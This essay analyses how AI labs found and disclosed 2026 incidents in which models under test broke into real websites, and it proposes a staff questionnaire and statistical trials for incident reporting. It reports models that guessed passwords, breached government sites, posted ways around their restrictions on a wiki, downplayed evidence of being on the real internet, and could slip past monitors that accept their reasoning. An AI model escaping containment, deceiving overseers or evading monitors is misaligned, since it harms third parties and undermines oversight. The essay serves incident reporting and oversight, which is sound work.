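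A model used as the reviewer may miss an incident because it accepts the reviewed model's account of events. Anthropic separately tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, because they accepted that reasoning too. The large search did identify this incident, but a model reviewer might still miss a less conspicuous one for the same reason.

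METR warned in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which draws on an assessment from February and March 2026, that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to catch or report. The January break-in had already happened by then, but questioning staff in the spring could not have uncovered it, because even an Anthropic engineer who answered every question honestly would have left it out.

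### Google and the German wiki

The time between learning of an incident and telling the public ranged from a day to about seven weeks. Google took the longest. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal approached it.

Google attributed the incidents to "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google said the model had treated the companies' websites as part of the exercise and stopped once it identified them as real. Google also said it had contacted the companies.

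One problem with this reason is that a model's beliefs don't change what happened to the company whose password it guessed. Another is that those beliefs are hard to judge quickly. In July, Anthropic said much the same about its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it published them anyway. By September, further analysis suggested that its models had played down evidence that they were on the real internet, and Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. If it had applied Google's test in July, it might not have disclosed incidents it now considers cases of misalignment.

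OpenAI's agents had made about 18,000 posts on a German programming wiki, which they used to share answers and ways around their restrictions. According to OffSeq's *OpenAI admits it didn't disclose rogue AI wiki hijacking incident*, the company did not publish this because it had classed it as misalignment and not as a security breach. Google, by contrast, had said nothing because it saw no misalignment. Both companies would have to answer yes to a behaviourally specific question, such as "Did a model post on or log in to a real website outside the test?"

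OpenAI accepts that the two categories are becoming hard to separate, and in September it said it would publish a framework for reporting misalignment incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding existing laws would be a more durable solution. His point applies to any framework in which the company categorizes its own incidents.

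### Why Australia heard late

OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites in June, during training and testing. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, in a review of past activity begun after the Hugging Face break-in. It notified the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance system, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September.

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had waited to notify the government because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. Albanese objected that the notice came almost three months after the event, and that OpenAI had sent it only as an email to a generic government inbox. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary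 findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, went to Sydney to face a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) covers the hearing on 6 October.

OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of the three months. Even if it had told Canberra on the day it found the breach, the news would have come about two months late. Critics understandably focused on the remaining four weeks, when OpenAI chose to wait. But the earlier delay matters more for complete reporting, because without the review the agencies might never have heard about the breach.

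SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists four bodies whose websites or systems were involved. OpenAI said the activity involving one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". OpenAI may well be right, but it was judging its own model's conduct on another organisation's website, and a website's owner is usually better placed to say what the site permits.

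Anthropic published six days after finding its incidents and then had to correct both the number and the explanation, while OpenAI waited for a full account in the Australian case and had to apologise for waiting. Anthropic's errors did less harm than OpenAI's delay, because an organisation that receives an early, partial notice can check its logs and change its passwords without knowing why the model acted as it did. A report form could therefore ask for the known facts first and the explanation later.

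### Irregular, Meta and the number of incidents

Irregular published its account in August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published theirs but before Google did. It said it timed the post to respect its customers' disclosure processes. It also said the disclosures referred to one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents", but it gave no total.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't make several events one incident. He also complained that the post gave no dates and didn't name anyone responsible for the repairs. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. His objection about counting is persuasive. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, where a fictional company shared its name with a real website, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different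 scenarios.

The labs' own figures add up to nine incidents in Irregular's tests: four at Anthropic, three at Google and one each at OpenAI and Meta. There may have been fewer than nine victims, since models from different labs could have attacked the same website. Counting by test run would give a higher figure, because one of Anthropic's incidents took place over four runs. The count in the British institute's case also depends on the unit. OpenAI reported 19 events, two of them involving its own model, while Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did something unsanctioned in nine of 43 runs. If a form requests the number of incidents without defining the unit, people who agree on all the facts could give any of these numbers.

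Meta blamed the incident on a configuration error by Irregular and said it was investigating, according to a Reuters story in The News. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement very brief and vague. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's own containment and its detection of unusual activity were adequate. Even if the error was Irregular's, Meta could have been monitoring its own model.

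### Why the disclosures came together

The labs may have made these disclosures within a few weeks of each other for reasons other than OpenAI's example. The most obvious alternative is Irregular's notices, which explain how OpenAI learned of its second incident. The notices probably explain Meta's and Google's disclosures too, but they cannot explain Anthropic's, because Anthropic was the one that told Irregular.

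Irregular's notices seem to have resulted from OpenAI's disclosure, which led Anthropic to search its logs. Anthropic then alerted Irregular, which alerted the other labs. If that is right, one published incident led indirectly to the discovery of nine more. But the nine aren't separate confirmations that examples work, because only one lab is known to have searched its own records in response to a rival's disclosure. The alerts followed from what it found.

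The press seems to have influenced whether labs disclosed incidents more than whether they found them. Google confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper asked. It is less clear whether Meta disclosed its incident before the press reported it. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with breaking the story on Thursday 6 August, but the senator's letter and the Reuters story date Meta's disclosure to the day before. Publicity may also have pushed Anthropic to search, since a lab that might have a similar problem would rather announce it than have the press report it first. Anthropic's stated motive doesn't show whether it was responding to the information in OpenAI's disclosure or to the embarrassment the disclosure caused. The timing is slight evidence that the information mattered. Hugging Face had announced the attack about a week before Anthropic's review began, but Anthropic acted only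 after OpenAI revealed that the attacker was a model a lab was testing, which raised the question of whether Anthropic's own tests had caused similar incidents.

Pressure from officials mostly came too late to have caused the first discoveries. The senator wrote on 7 August and Representative Casar on 10 August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had published. Political attention may have encouraged the later disclosures. It has also led to requests for totals, which OpenAI has not provided. In his second letter, Casar complains that the company acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but declined to describe or count it.

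Reporting laws could discourage companies from searching their logs for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that in Europe the duty to report a serious incident begins when a company knows about it, and that finding out is expensive. A company that never searches saves that expense and may never have anything to report. Requiring companies to review their logs would remove that advantage.

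Growing model capability explains the incidents better than it explains the timing of the disclosures. OpenAI's models needed considerable skill to break out of their sealed environment. But the incidents happened in January, April, May, June and July, and the labs discovered nearly all of them between 20 July and the end of August. If growing capability had caused this cluster of discoveries, labs would have found the January incident in January. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden outbreak in late summer, even though the incidents were spread over at least seven months. Irregular also argues that its case reveals little about any particular model, because the website lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken in.

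Observers disagree about how much the incidents have in common. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces them to one faulty test environment. It therefore treats them as a problem with managing suppliers rather than a capability problem, as it would be if four labs had lost control of four models. ComplexDiscovery argues that the cases involved distinct failures of containment, configuration and authorisation, and shouldn't be treated as one escape repeated four times. Both are partly right, since Constantin's explanation fits the incidents in Irregular's tests, but not the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian agencies, or the British institute's case, where testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

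### Milder incidents and a rule for reporting them

The survey experiments suggest that cues would mostly add mild events, because people rarely forget serious ones. At Anthropic, the serious incidents came out first. On 9 October, more than two months after the break-ins, the company published cases it considers significantly less severe. Some involved websites of American federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency.

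One reason for the reversed order may be that nobody at Anthropic had known about the break-ins, so finding them didn't depend on memory. A log review can find a serious event as easily as a trivial one. OpenAI's example was also dramatic, and it led Anthropic to look for something equally dramatic. A lab that wants reports of incidents involving paywalls and web forms probably has to name them. The order could equally reflect priorities, since a company with limited staff would sensibly deal with intrusions first.

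In September, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. The October report is part of an effort to publish such findings more often. Anthropic had previously published them mainly in the documents that accompany each new model and in risk reports every three to six months.

Published criteria would let outsiders distinguish an incident a lab missed from one it left out on purpose. They would have to settle at least the points the labs differed on in 2026: whether an event counts when the model believed it was in a simulation, whether several runs against one target are one incident, and how soon the lab must tell the affected organisation. Criteria can also hide incidents. OpenAI already had a disclosure criterion when it set aside the case of the Australian Institute of Health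 and Welfare. If a lab also published the number of events that fell below its threshold, with a one-line description of each, readers could judge whether the threshold was appropriate.

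## A prompted incident questionnaire for AI labs and databases

A lab can apply its publication criteria only to incidents it knows about. Current reporting forms do little to help it learn of more incidents, because most of them start from an event that someone has already decided to report. A questionnaire that helps staff remember and recognise incidents has to start before that decision.

### What the current forms ask

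The AI Incident Database designed its form for published documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells contributors to enter an article's address, title, author, dates and full text. Contributors then classify the report as an incident or an "issue", which is a hazard that has not yet led to a specific event. Editors add a summary of about 500 characters and name the developer, the operator, the system and the people harmed. This suits an archive of public allegations, but an engineer who saw something odd last week has no article to enter. AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, has the same limit because it requires links to trusted coverage. Most of its questions take free-text answers.

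On its website, the AI Incident Database gives three examples of incidents: a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that crashes a market, and a facial recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested. These are clearly incidents, and the food survey experiments suggest that obvious examples add little. On the same page, the database urges people to submit an event when in doubt, which should help more than the examples do with mild cases.

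The EU's template for the most powerful general-purpose models is more detailed. A company must supply nine items, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. Seven go in an initial report, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the evidence. The root cause and any related patterns can follow later. Near misses come up only in the ninth item, as possible patterns connected to a serious incident, so the form has no place for a near miss that led to nothing.

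California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal for reports under SB 53, open to developers and the public according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The California Legislature required each report to include the date, a short, plain description, whether the incident involved a model's internal use, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. To give those reasons, the person reporting has to match the event to a legal definition, a step that behaviourally specific questions let people skip.

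The US guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), is a set of ten voluntary practices, so companies have to turn it into questions themselves. It defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A footnote gives examples of control incidents outside computer security, such as contacting outsiders, making payments or moving physical equipment without permission. These would make good checklist items because an engineer might not think of them.

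Definitions of "near miss" differ. Suppose an agent tries to email a stranger and the lab's own filter blocks the message. Under the US guidance, this would probably count as a near miss if the filter might easily have failed. Atherton and McGregor would usually exclude it, because they count a near harm only when something independent of the system prevented the damage. A questionnaire therefore has to specify whether blocked attempts count.

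| Instrument | Open description | Categories or examples | Near misses | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database form | The source's text and a short summary | Incident or issue; three dramatic examples on the website | If something outside the system prevented the harm | None |
| EU template for general-purpose models | Harm, chain of events, evidence and response | The Act's list of serious harms decides what to report | Only as patterns linked to a serious incident | None; a report covers one incident or several similar ones |
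| California's SB 53 report | A short, plain statement | The reporter explains why the event qualifies | No | None |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Not a form | Definitions and a few examples | Yes | None |

These instruments are used only after an event, so a company that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may never have asked its staff. A regular request would help distinguish the two. It could follow the timetable California already uses for large developers, who must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

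### What four companies told METR

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by METR, which later investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, but those dates are not a recall period for incidents. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions on set topics. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists some of these topics, including how the companies used agents internally, how they monitored them, and whether they had seen misleading written reasoning from a model.

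METR's catalogue of incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions now has 44 entries. The table shows where they came from.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published documents on new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

The companies privately contributed two incidents, less than 5% of the catalogue. They may have known of more, because METR was not trying to count every incident. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those it considered most interesting. It also left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The 21 entries from Anthropic's documents partly reflect how much Anthropic publishes, so they are poor evidence that its models behave worse than those of Google or Meta, which contributed no public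 entries.

The terms of the pilot also limited what readers could learn. A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The four named companies could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

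METR discloses these terms itself, and it probably needed some of them to get four rivals to take part. Importantly, the companies could not veto the final report, but they had two easy ways to keep an embarrassing incident out of it. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose. One useful standard would be to publish the number of companies that started, so that readers could at least see whether any had quietly withdrawn.

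### Before the first question

Suppose a lab sends a short questionnaire each quarter to every team that trains, tests or uses its models. Two or three people on each team answer separately, and the lab merges their reports.

The lab calls the form "Unexpected model behaviour", which is broader than "Security incidents". A sentence under the title lists the people who will read the answers. If the company's lawyers are among them, that sentence has to include them, because staff who find out later will not trust the next form.

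The form next lists the events the team reported last time. As in the American study of home repairs, this boundary helps people avoid reporting an old event again. The next question covers anything that has happened or come to light since that report. Including newly discovered events matters at an AI lab. In August, Anthropic found an intrusion from January, which a form restricted to events from the latest quarter would have excluded.

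### From the open question to the list

The form opens with a broad request: "Has any AI system your team builds, tests or uses done something nobody asked it to do, or come close? Describe each event in a sentence. Include any you are unsure about." Putting this before the list lets people mention things the lab hasn't thought of. The lab can also use the answers as a baseline for how many incidents staff report without cues.

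The list comes next. Here are five sample items.

| Purpose | Wording |
|---|---|
| Contact with the outside world | "Did a model, even once, submit a form on a real website during a test?" |
| Access | "Did a model use a password or key that nobody had given it for the task?" |
| Honesty | "Did a model report finishing work that it had not done?" |
| Near misses | "Did a model try to do something outside its task and fail, for instance because a filter blocked it?" |
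| Place of use | "Did anything unexpected happen in a test that an outside supplier ran for your team?" |

Each item describes something an engineer could have seen, so she doesn't need to decide whether it was a "loss of control". The words "even once" are there because people with a single lapse seem inclined to answer no to a plain yes-or-no question. Each item gives at most one example, since several examples from the same category can block other memories.

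The lab can take further items from existing lists. METR's examples of overreach include breaking out of a test environment and acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have, and its examples of deception include lying to users and erasing evidence. *AI Incident Response*, a presentation by the US standards agency NIST, adds misuse by outsiders, models that encourage a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Reward hacking may be too common for a questionnaire. If so, the lab should use its logs to count cases.

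Combining twelve kinds of behaviour with five places of use would take 60 items, while listing them separately takes only 17. The places could be training runs, the lab's own tests, suppliers' tests, internal use and customers' use. With the second list, people review the same quarter again by place, much as the crime survey's cues moved from weapons to places to offenders. A lab with an inventory of its test environments could also print the names of those each team used. "Did anything unexpected happen in the browser test you ran in November?" is probably a better cue than any general category.

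Every item needs an answer, because a blank could mean that nobody read it. The possible answers are "Yes", "No" and "We had no way of knowing". Without the third option, a team that never looked at its transcripts would have to answer no, and the lab would mistake a gap in monitoring for good behaviour. Some people will choose it to avoid thinking. But if half the teams choose it for suppliers' tests, the lab knows to start its next log review there.

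After the list, the form asks, "Did anything else happen that another team would want to know about?" The fault-tree experiment suggests that this question will recover only some of what the list leaves out. The answers also show the lab which items to add next time.

### Follow-ups, logs and feedback

The form asks for details only after the last item, so that people don't learn partway through that each yes creates more work. It then asks for the number of separate events and, for each one, what happened, when it happened, when somebody noticed, which model and test run were involved, and whether anyone outside the company was affected.

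The questionnaire should ask for separate dates for each stage of an incident. For the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Hoefer distinguishes between the dates of submission, detection and notification. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a draft template for high-risk systems, has separate fields for when the incident happened, when it was detected, and when the manufacturer realised it had to report it. An engineer can supply the first two dates, and the lab's compliance staff can add the third. Together they show whether a delay arose because nobody noticed the incident or because the company hesitated.

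The questionnaire also needs a rule for counting incidents. Hoefer describes another case from Anthropic's October disclosure, in which a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. An engineer could count this as one incident, two or 20. If the lab counts one incident for each task and cause, and records the number of actions separately, this is one incident with 20 submissions. Atherton and McGregor allow a whole campaign and its parts to have separate records when both are useful, but a lab that does this must avoid counting the same events twice.

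The engineer doesn't have to explain why the model acted as it did. Causes take time to establish, and Anthropic was too confident in its first explanation of its summer incidents. The EU template for general-purpose models also leaves the root cause for a later report. CSET, the Georgetown centre that recommended compulsory reporting, wants a full report to cover the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. Specialists can complete most of that from the transcript if the engineer has identified the right test run.

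After the team submits its answers, the lab asks it to do one search, for example for every outside website that its test runs contacted. Any incident found this way goes in a separate field, so that the lab can distinguish what people remembered from what they looked up. METR's catalogue gives some reason to expect that such searches will find incidents, because it contains no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in the catalogue. But an incident whose evidence an agent had erased would be the least likely to reach the catalogue.

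The team sees how its reporting compares with other teams' only after it has answered, so a typical number cannot influence its answers. For each team, the lab can show the share of transcripts the team reviewed and how many of its confirmed incidents it found itself. The lab should also tell people what came of their reports, which the South Australian doctors and nurses said they never heard.

### Operators who cannot see the logs

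A hospital or law firm that uses an AI agent sees what the agent did but usually not how, so it would mostly answer questions about passwords and test environments with "We had no way of knowing". An operator's form should describe results, with items such as "Did an AI tool send, change or delete something that nobody had asked it to?" and "Did you have to undo something an AI tool had done, or apologise for it?" The second item mentions apologies because people may remember apologising even if they have forgotten the error.

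To decide whether an AI system caused a harm, operators could use Atherton and McGregor's test for database editors, which is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. For example, if a receptionist would have sent a letter to the wrong address anyway, the AI tool that drafted it did not cause the harm.

A quarterly form comes too late for operators. If the developer deletes transcripts after 30 days, as Anthropic did by default in 2025, those from roughly the first two-thirds of the quarter are gone by the time operators answer. Operators should answer monthly or, better, report on the day of the incident. The form asks them to save the time, the account, the instruction they gave and any request number, because the developer needs these to find the transcript. The US guidance recommends that companies running agents set up a channel for reports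 from affected third parties, which would give operators somewhere to send their reports.

The division of labour is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until those responsibilities are clear, a contract between the developer and the operator could state how long the developer keeps transcripts after the operator reports a problem. Professional secrecy is easier to handle, because the operator can write "a client" and "a contract" instead of names.

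### A public database

People usually come to a public database to report one event. A long checklist at the start would drive many of them away, so the form should begin with a description of the event, followed by the question "Has this system done anything else like it?" A reporting period makes no sense here, but the form should still record the date of each event.

The more important change would be to let people report what they saw themselves. The AI Incident Database already lets organisations involved in an incident give their own account, using a form described in its *Introducing AI Incident Responses*. Engineers and users who have no public source to cite need something similar. The database records publicly documented allegations, so it would have to keep first-hand accounts in a separate category until someone had checked them.

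Checking reports could take a lot of work. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes an open call for clear, reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The call received 295 submissions, and nine won awards. The contest rewarded convincing examples, so the other 286 weren't necessarily false. Reading all 295 at 15 minutes each would take about 74 hours.

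Better wording on the public form would also affect only some of the incident reports. The AI Incident Database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, nearly six times as many as all its anonymous contributors combined. For an editor who searches the news, a fixed set of search terms for each kind of behaviour and each industry would serve the same purpose as a checklist.

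A database could also send the operator's questionnaire to a regular panel of, say, 300 organisations. It would then get answers from organisations with nothing to report, which never fill in a public form. If 45 of the 300 reported an incident in a quarter, the database could publish a rate of 15%. Voluntary submissions cannot produce such a rate, because nobody knows how many people would have submitted an incident if they had seen one.

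### Testing the questionnaire on teams

This design is based on studies of crime victims, patients, students and doctors, so a lab should test the questionnaire before relying on it. An easy first step is to ask ten engineers to think aloud as they answer. If three of them assume that "a real website" excludes the company's own site, the lab can reword the item.

A trial comes next. Half the teams, chosen at random, receive the open question alone, and the other half receive the whole form. The main result is the share of teams with at least one confirmed incident. Suppose the lab expects the list to raise that share from 20% to 40%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise if it is real, and a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of teams needed in each half is approximately

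*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and 7.85 reflects the chosen error rates. With 0.2 and 0.4, this gives 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 teams in each half. A smaller effect is much harder to detect. A rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 teams in each half.

A team given the open question may hear about the list from engineers on another team. The Portuguese trial of educational visits avoided this problem by assigning whole areas, and a lab could assign whole departments. But teams in the same department tend to have similar incidents, so each additional team adds less information. The required number of teams is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of teams in a department and ρ is the correlation between them. With eight teams per department and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, and the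 lab would need 136 teams, or 17 departments, in each half of its trial.

There are too few frontier labs to test the new form by randomly assigning whole companies to receive it. If two of five labs received it, there would be only ten possible pairs, so even if both reported more incidents than any of the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. A developer with thousands of operators, its business customers, could randomly assign 160 of them and learn within a quarter whether the new form increases reporting.

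The lab could test two changes with the same 160 teams. It might promise confidentiality to half of each group, so that 40 teams get neither change, 40 get the list, 40 get the promise and 40 get both. The lab could then compare the 80 teams that got each change with the 80 that didn't. This works well if the two changes don't affect each other. Switching teams from one form to the other halfway through would be less useful, because people who have seen the list will remember it.

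Reviewers should judge the reports without knowing which form produced them. They can compare the forms by the number of confirmed incidents, the share of false reports and the hours spent on each additional incident. One item should describe something the system could not have done, to show how many people say yes by mistake.

The lab also needs some events that it already knows about. The US guidance recommends drills that cover reporting as well as detection and response. A lab could plant a harmless scripted event in every team's test runs, such as a model posting to a dummy website, and count the teams that mention it on each form. If 12 of 80 teams report it with the open question and 36 of 80 with the list, completeness for that kind of event has risen from 15% to 45%. Staff should know that drills take place, though not when, because people who discover an undeclared test of their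 honesty may report less afterwards.

### Estimating what staff and logs both missed

Nobody knows how many incidents a perfect questionnaire would find. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer of 2026. A lab can roughly estimate its own total by comparing its staff's reports with a log review, as researchers do with injury logs and compensation claims.

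Suppose staff report 30 confirmed incidents in a quarter, a log review finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The formula for two incomplete lists gives an estimated total of 30 × 40 ÷ 12, or 100. The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither. Because the overlap is so small, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130, even allowing only for chance.

As with workplace injuries, the estimate is too low if the same conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists. The table shows how 125 real incidents could produce the same three figures.

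| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| Reported by staff | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found in logs | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| On both lists | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 75 | 100 |

The formula gives the right answer within each group, but applied to all the incidents together it gives 100 and misses 25. The lab can therefore improve its total by estimating each kind of incident separately, although an overlap of two is too small to rely on. The formula cannot count incidents that neither source could have picked up, such as those in deleted transcripts from runs nobody watched.

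The two sources can also influence each other. If reviewers tell staff about eight of their discoveries before the questionnaire goes out, and staff then report them, the staff list grows to 38 incidents and the overlap to 20. The estimate falls to 76, though the models haven't changed. This is another reason to collect answers from memory before asking anyone to search the logs. If reviewers instead skip test runs that staff have already reported, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

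Automated monitoring makes staff reports and log reviews less independent. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in test environments. If staff learn of incidents from a monitor's alerts and the log review uses the same monitor, the two lists will agree because both come from that monitor. The lab could ask staff how they learned of each incident and leave out those they learned of from an alert.

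Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If a clerk fails to match the reports of two of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 100 to 120. Putting the test run's number on every report prevents most of these mistakes.

### Boxes to tick

A list of 17 items can invite people to answer no 17 times, and managers may come to treat a completed form as proof that nothing happened. Leaving out a "no to all" button makes automatic answers a little harder, but the main protection is to check some of the forms. Each quarter, reviewers could read the transcripts of 30 randomly chosen teams that answered no to everything. If they find nothing, the share of such teams with a missed incident could still be as high as about 10%. If they find incidents at six of the 30, the lab knows that a no on the form is weak evidence that nothing happened.

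Requiring a manager to certify that a team had no incidents would probably make reports less complete, because anyone who later remembered one would have to contradict her. Teams should be able to amend an old answer without explaining why they didn't report the incident the first time.

People can also learn to avoid fixed reporting criteria. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* gives the example of American banking, where a 1970 law made banks file a standard report on any transaction above $10,000. Criminals found ways to move money without triggering a report. Congress later added a suspicious activity report, which has room for free text and covers a wider range of behaviour. An AI lab that asked only about payments above a certain value would have a similar problem, which is another reason to keep the open question.

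### Lists that go out of date

A list of examples written for chatbots is of little use to a team that runs agents. The AI Incident Database expanded its standard terms for AI agents and coding assistants in its October 2026 guide. By then, users had been posting for months about agents that deleted their email or wiped a production system.

Other reporting systems deal with this by revising their forms. The US Treasury updates the categories in the suspicious activity report as new trends emerge. In November 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to its form for reporting computer attacks (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). It also removed duplicate questions (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*), which can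 help keep a revised form from getting longer.

A lab could keep ten items unchanged for several years and review the other seven every quarter. When two teams describe the same unlisted behaviour under "anything else", it becomes an item. The lab can drop an item that nobody has ticked for a year, unless it covers something rare and serious, such as a model copying itself to another computer. Every report should include the form's version number. When the core items change, half the teams should keep using the old version for one more quarter so that the lab can measure how much the new form itself changes what teams report.

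A new behaviour still gets onto the list only if someone notices it and writes it under "anything else". Log reviewers are more likely to find the first example if they read some transcripts at random, without looking for anything on the list.

### Answers that become evidence

Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want that information. A dated "yes" on a questionnaire may also start a legal deadline, such as California's 15-day deadline. A company lawyer could therefore reasonably prefer that nobody ask about incidents.

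The law offers partial protection. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. In California, CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. The reports go to the governor and legislators, and companies may redact what they regard as trade secrets. From 2027, the state will publish its own report on the incidents it receives. But a report withheld from the public may still be used in court. These rules also apply only to reports made to the authorities, so a lab's internal questionnaire has no such protection unless a safe harbour covers it.

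A careful form reduces the risk by asking what the model did and which test run contains the evidence, without asking staff to assign blame or guess whether a law applies. Leaving questions about causes until later protects both the company and the quality of the data.

Not asking staff about incidents also has legal risks. The transcripts exist whether or not anyone fills in a form, and under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, companies keep their incident documentation for at least five years. If a court later sees a transcript of an intrusion, a company that asked its staff every quarter can show that it was looking for incidents, while one that avoided asking has to explain why. This argument is weaker for a minor incident that no outsider would ever discover. In that case, a lawyer's advice to stay silent may be sound for the company, even though it leaves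 the record incomplete.
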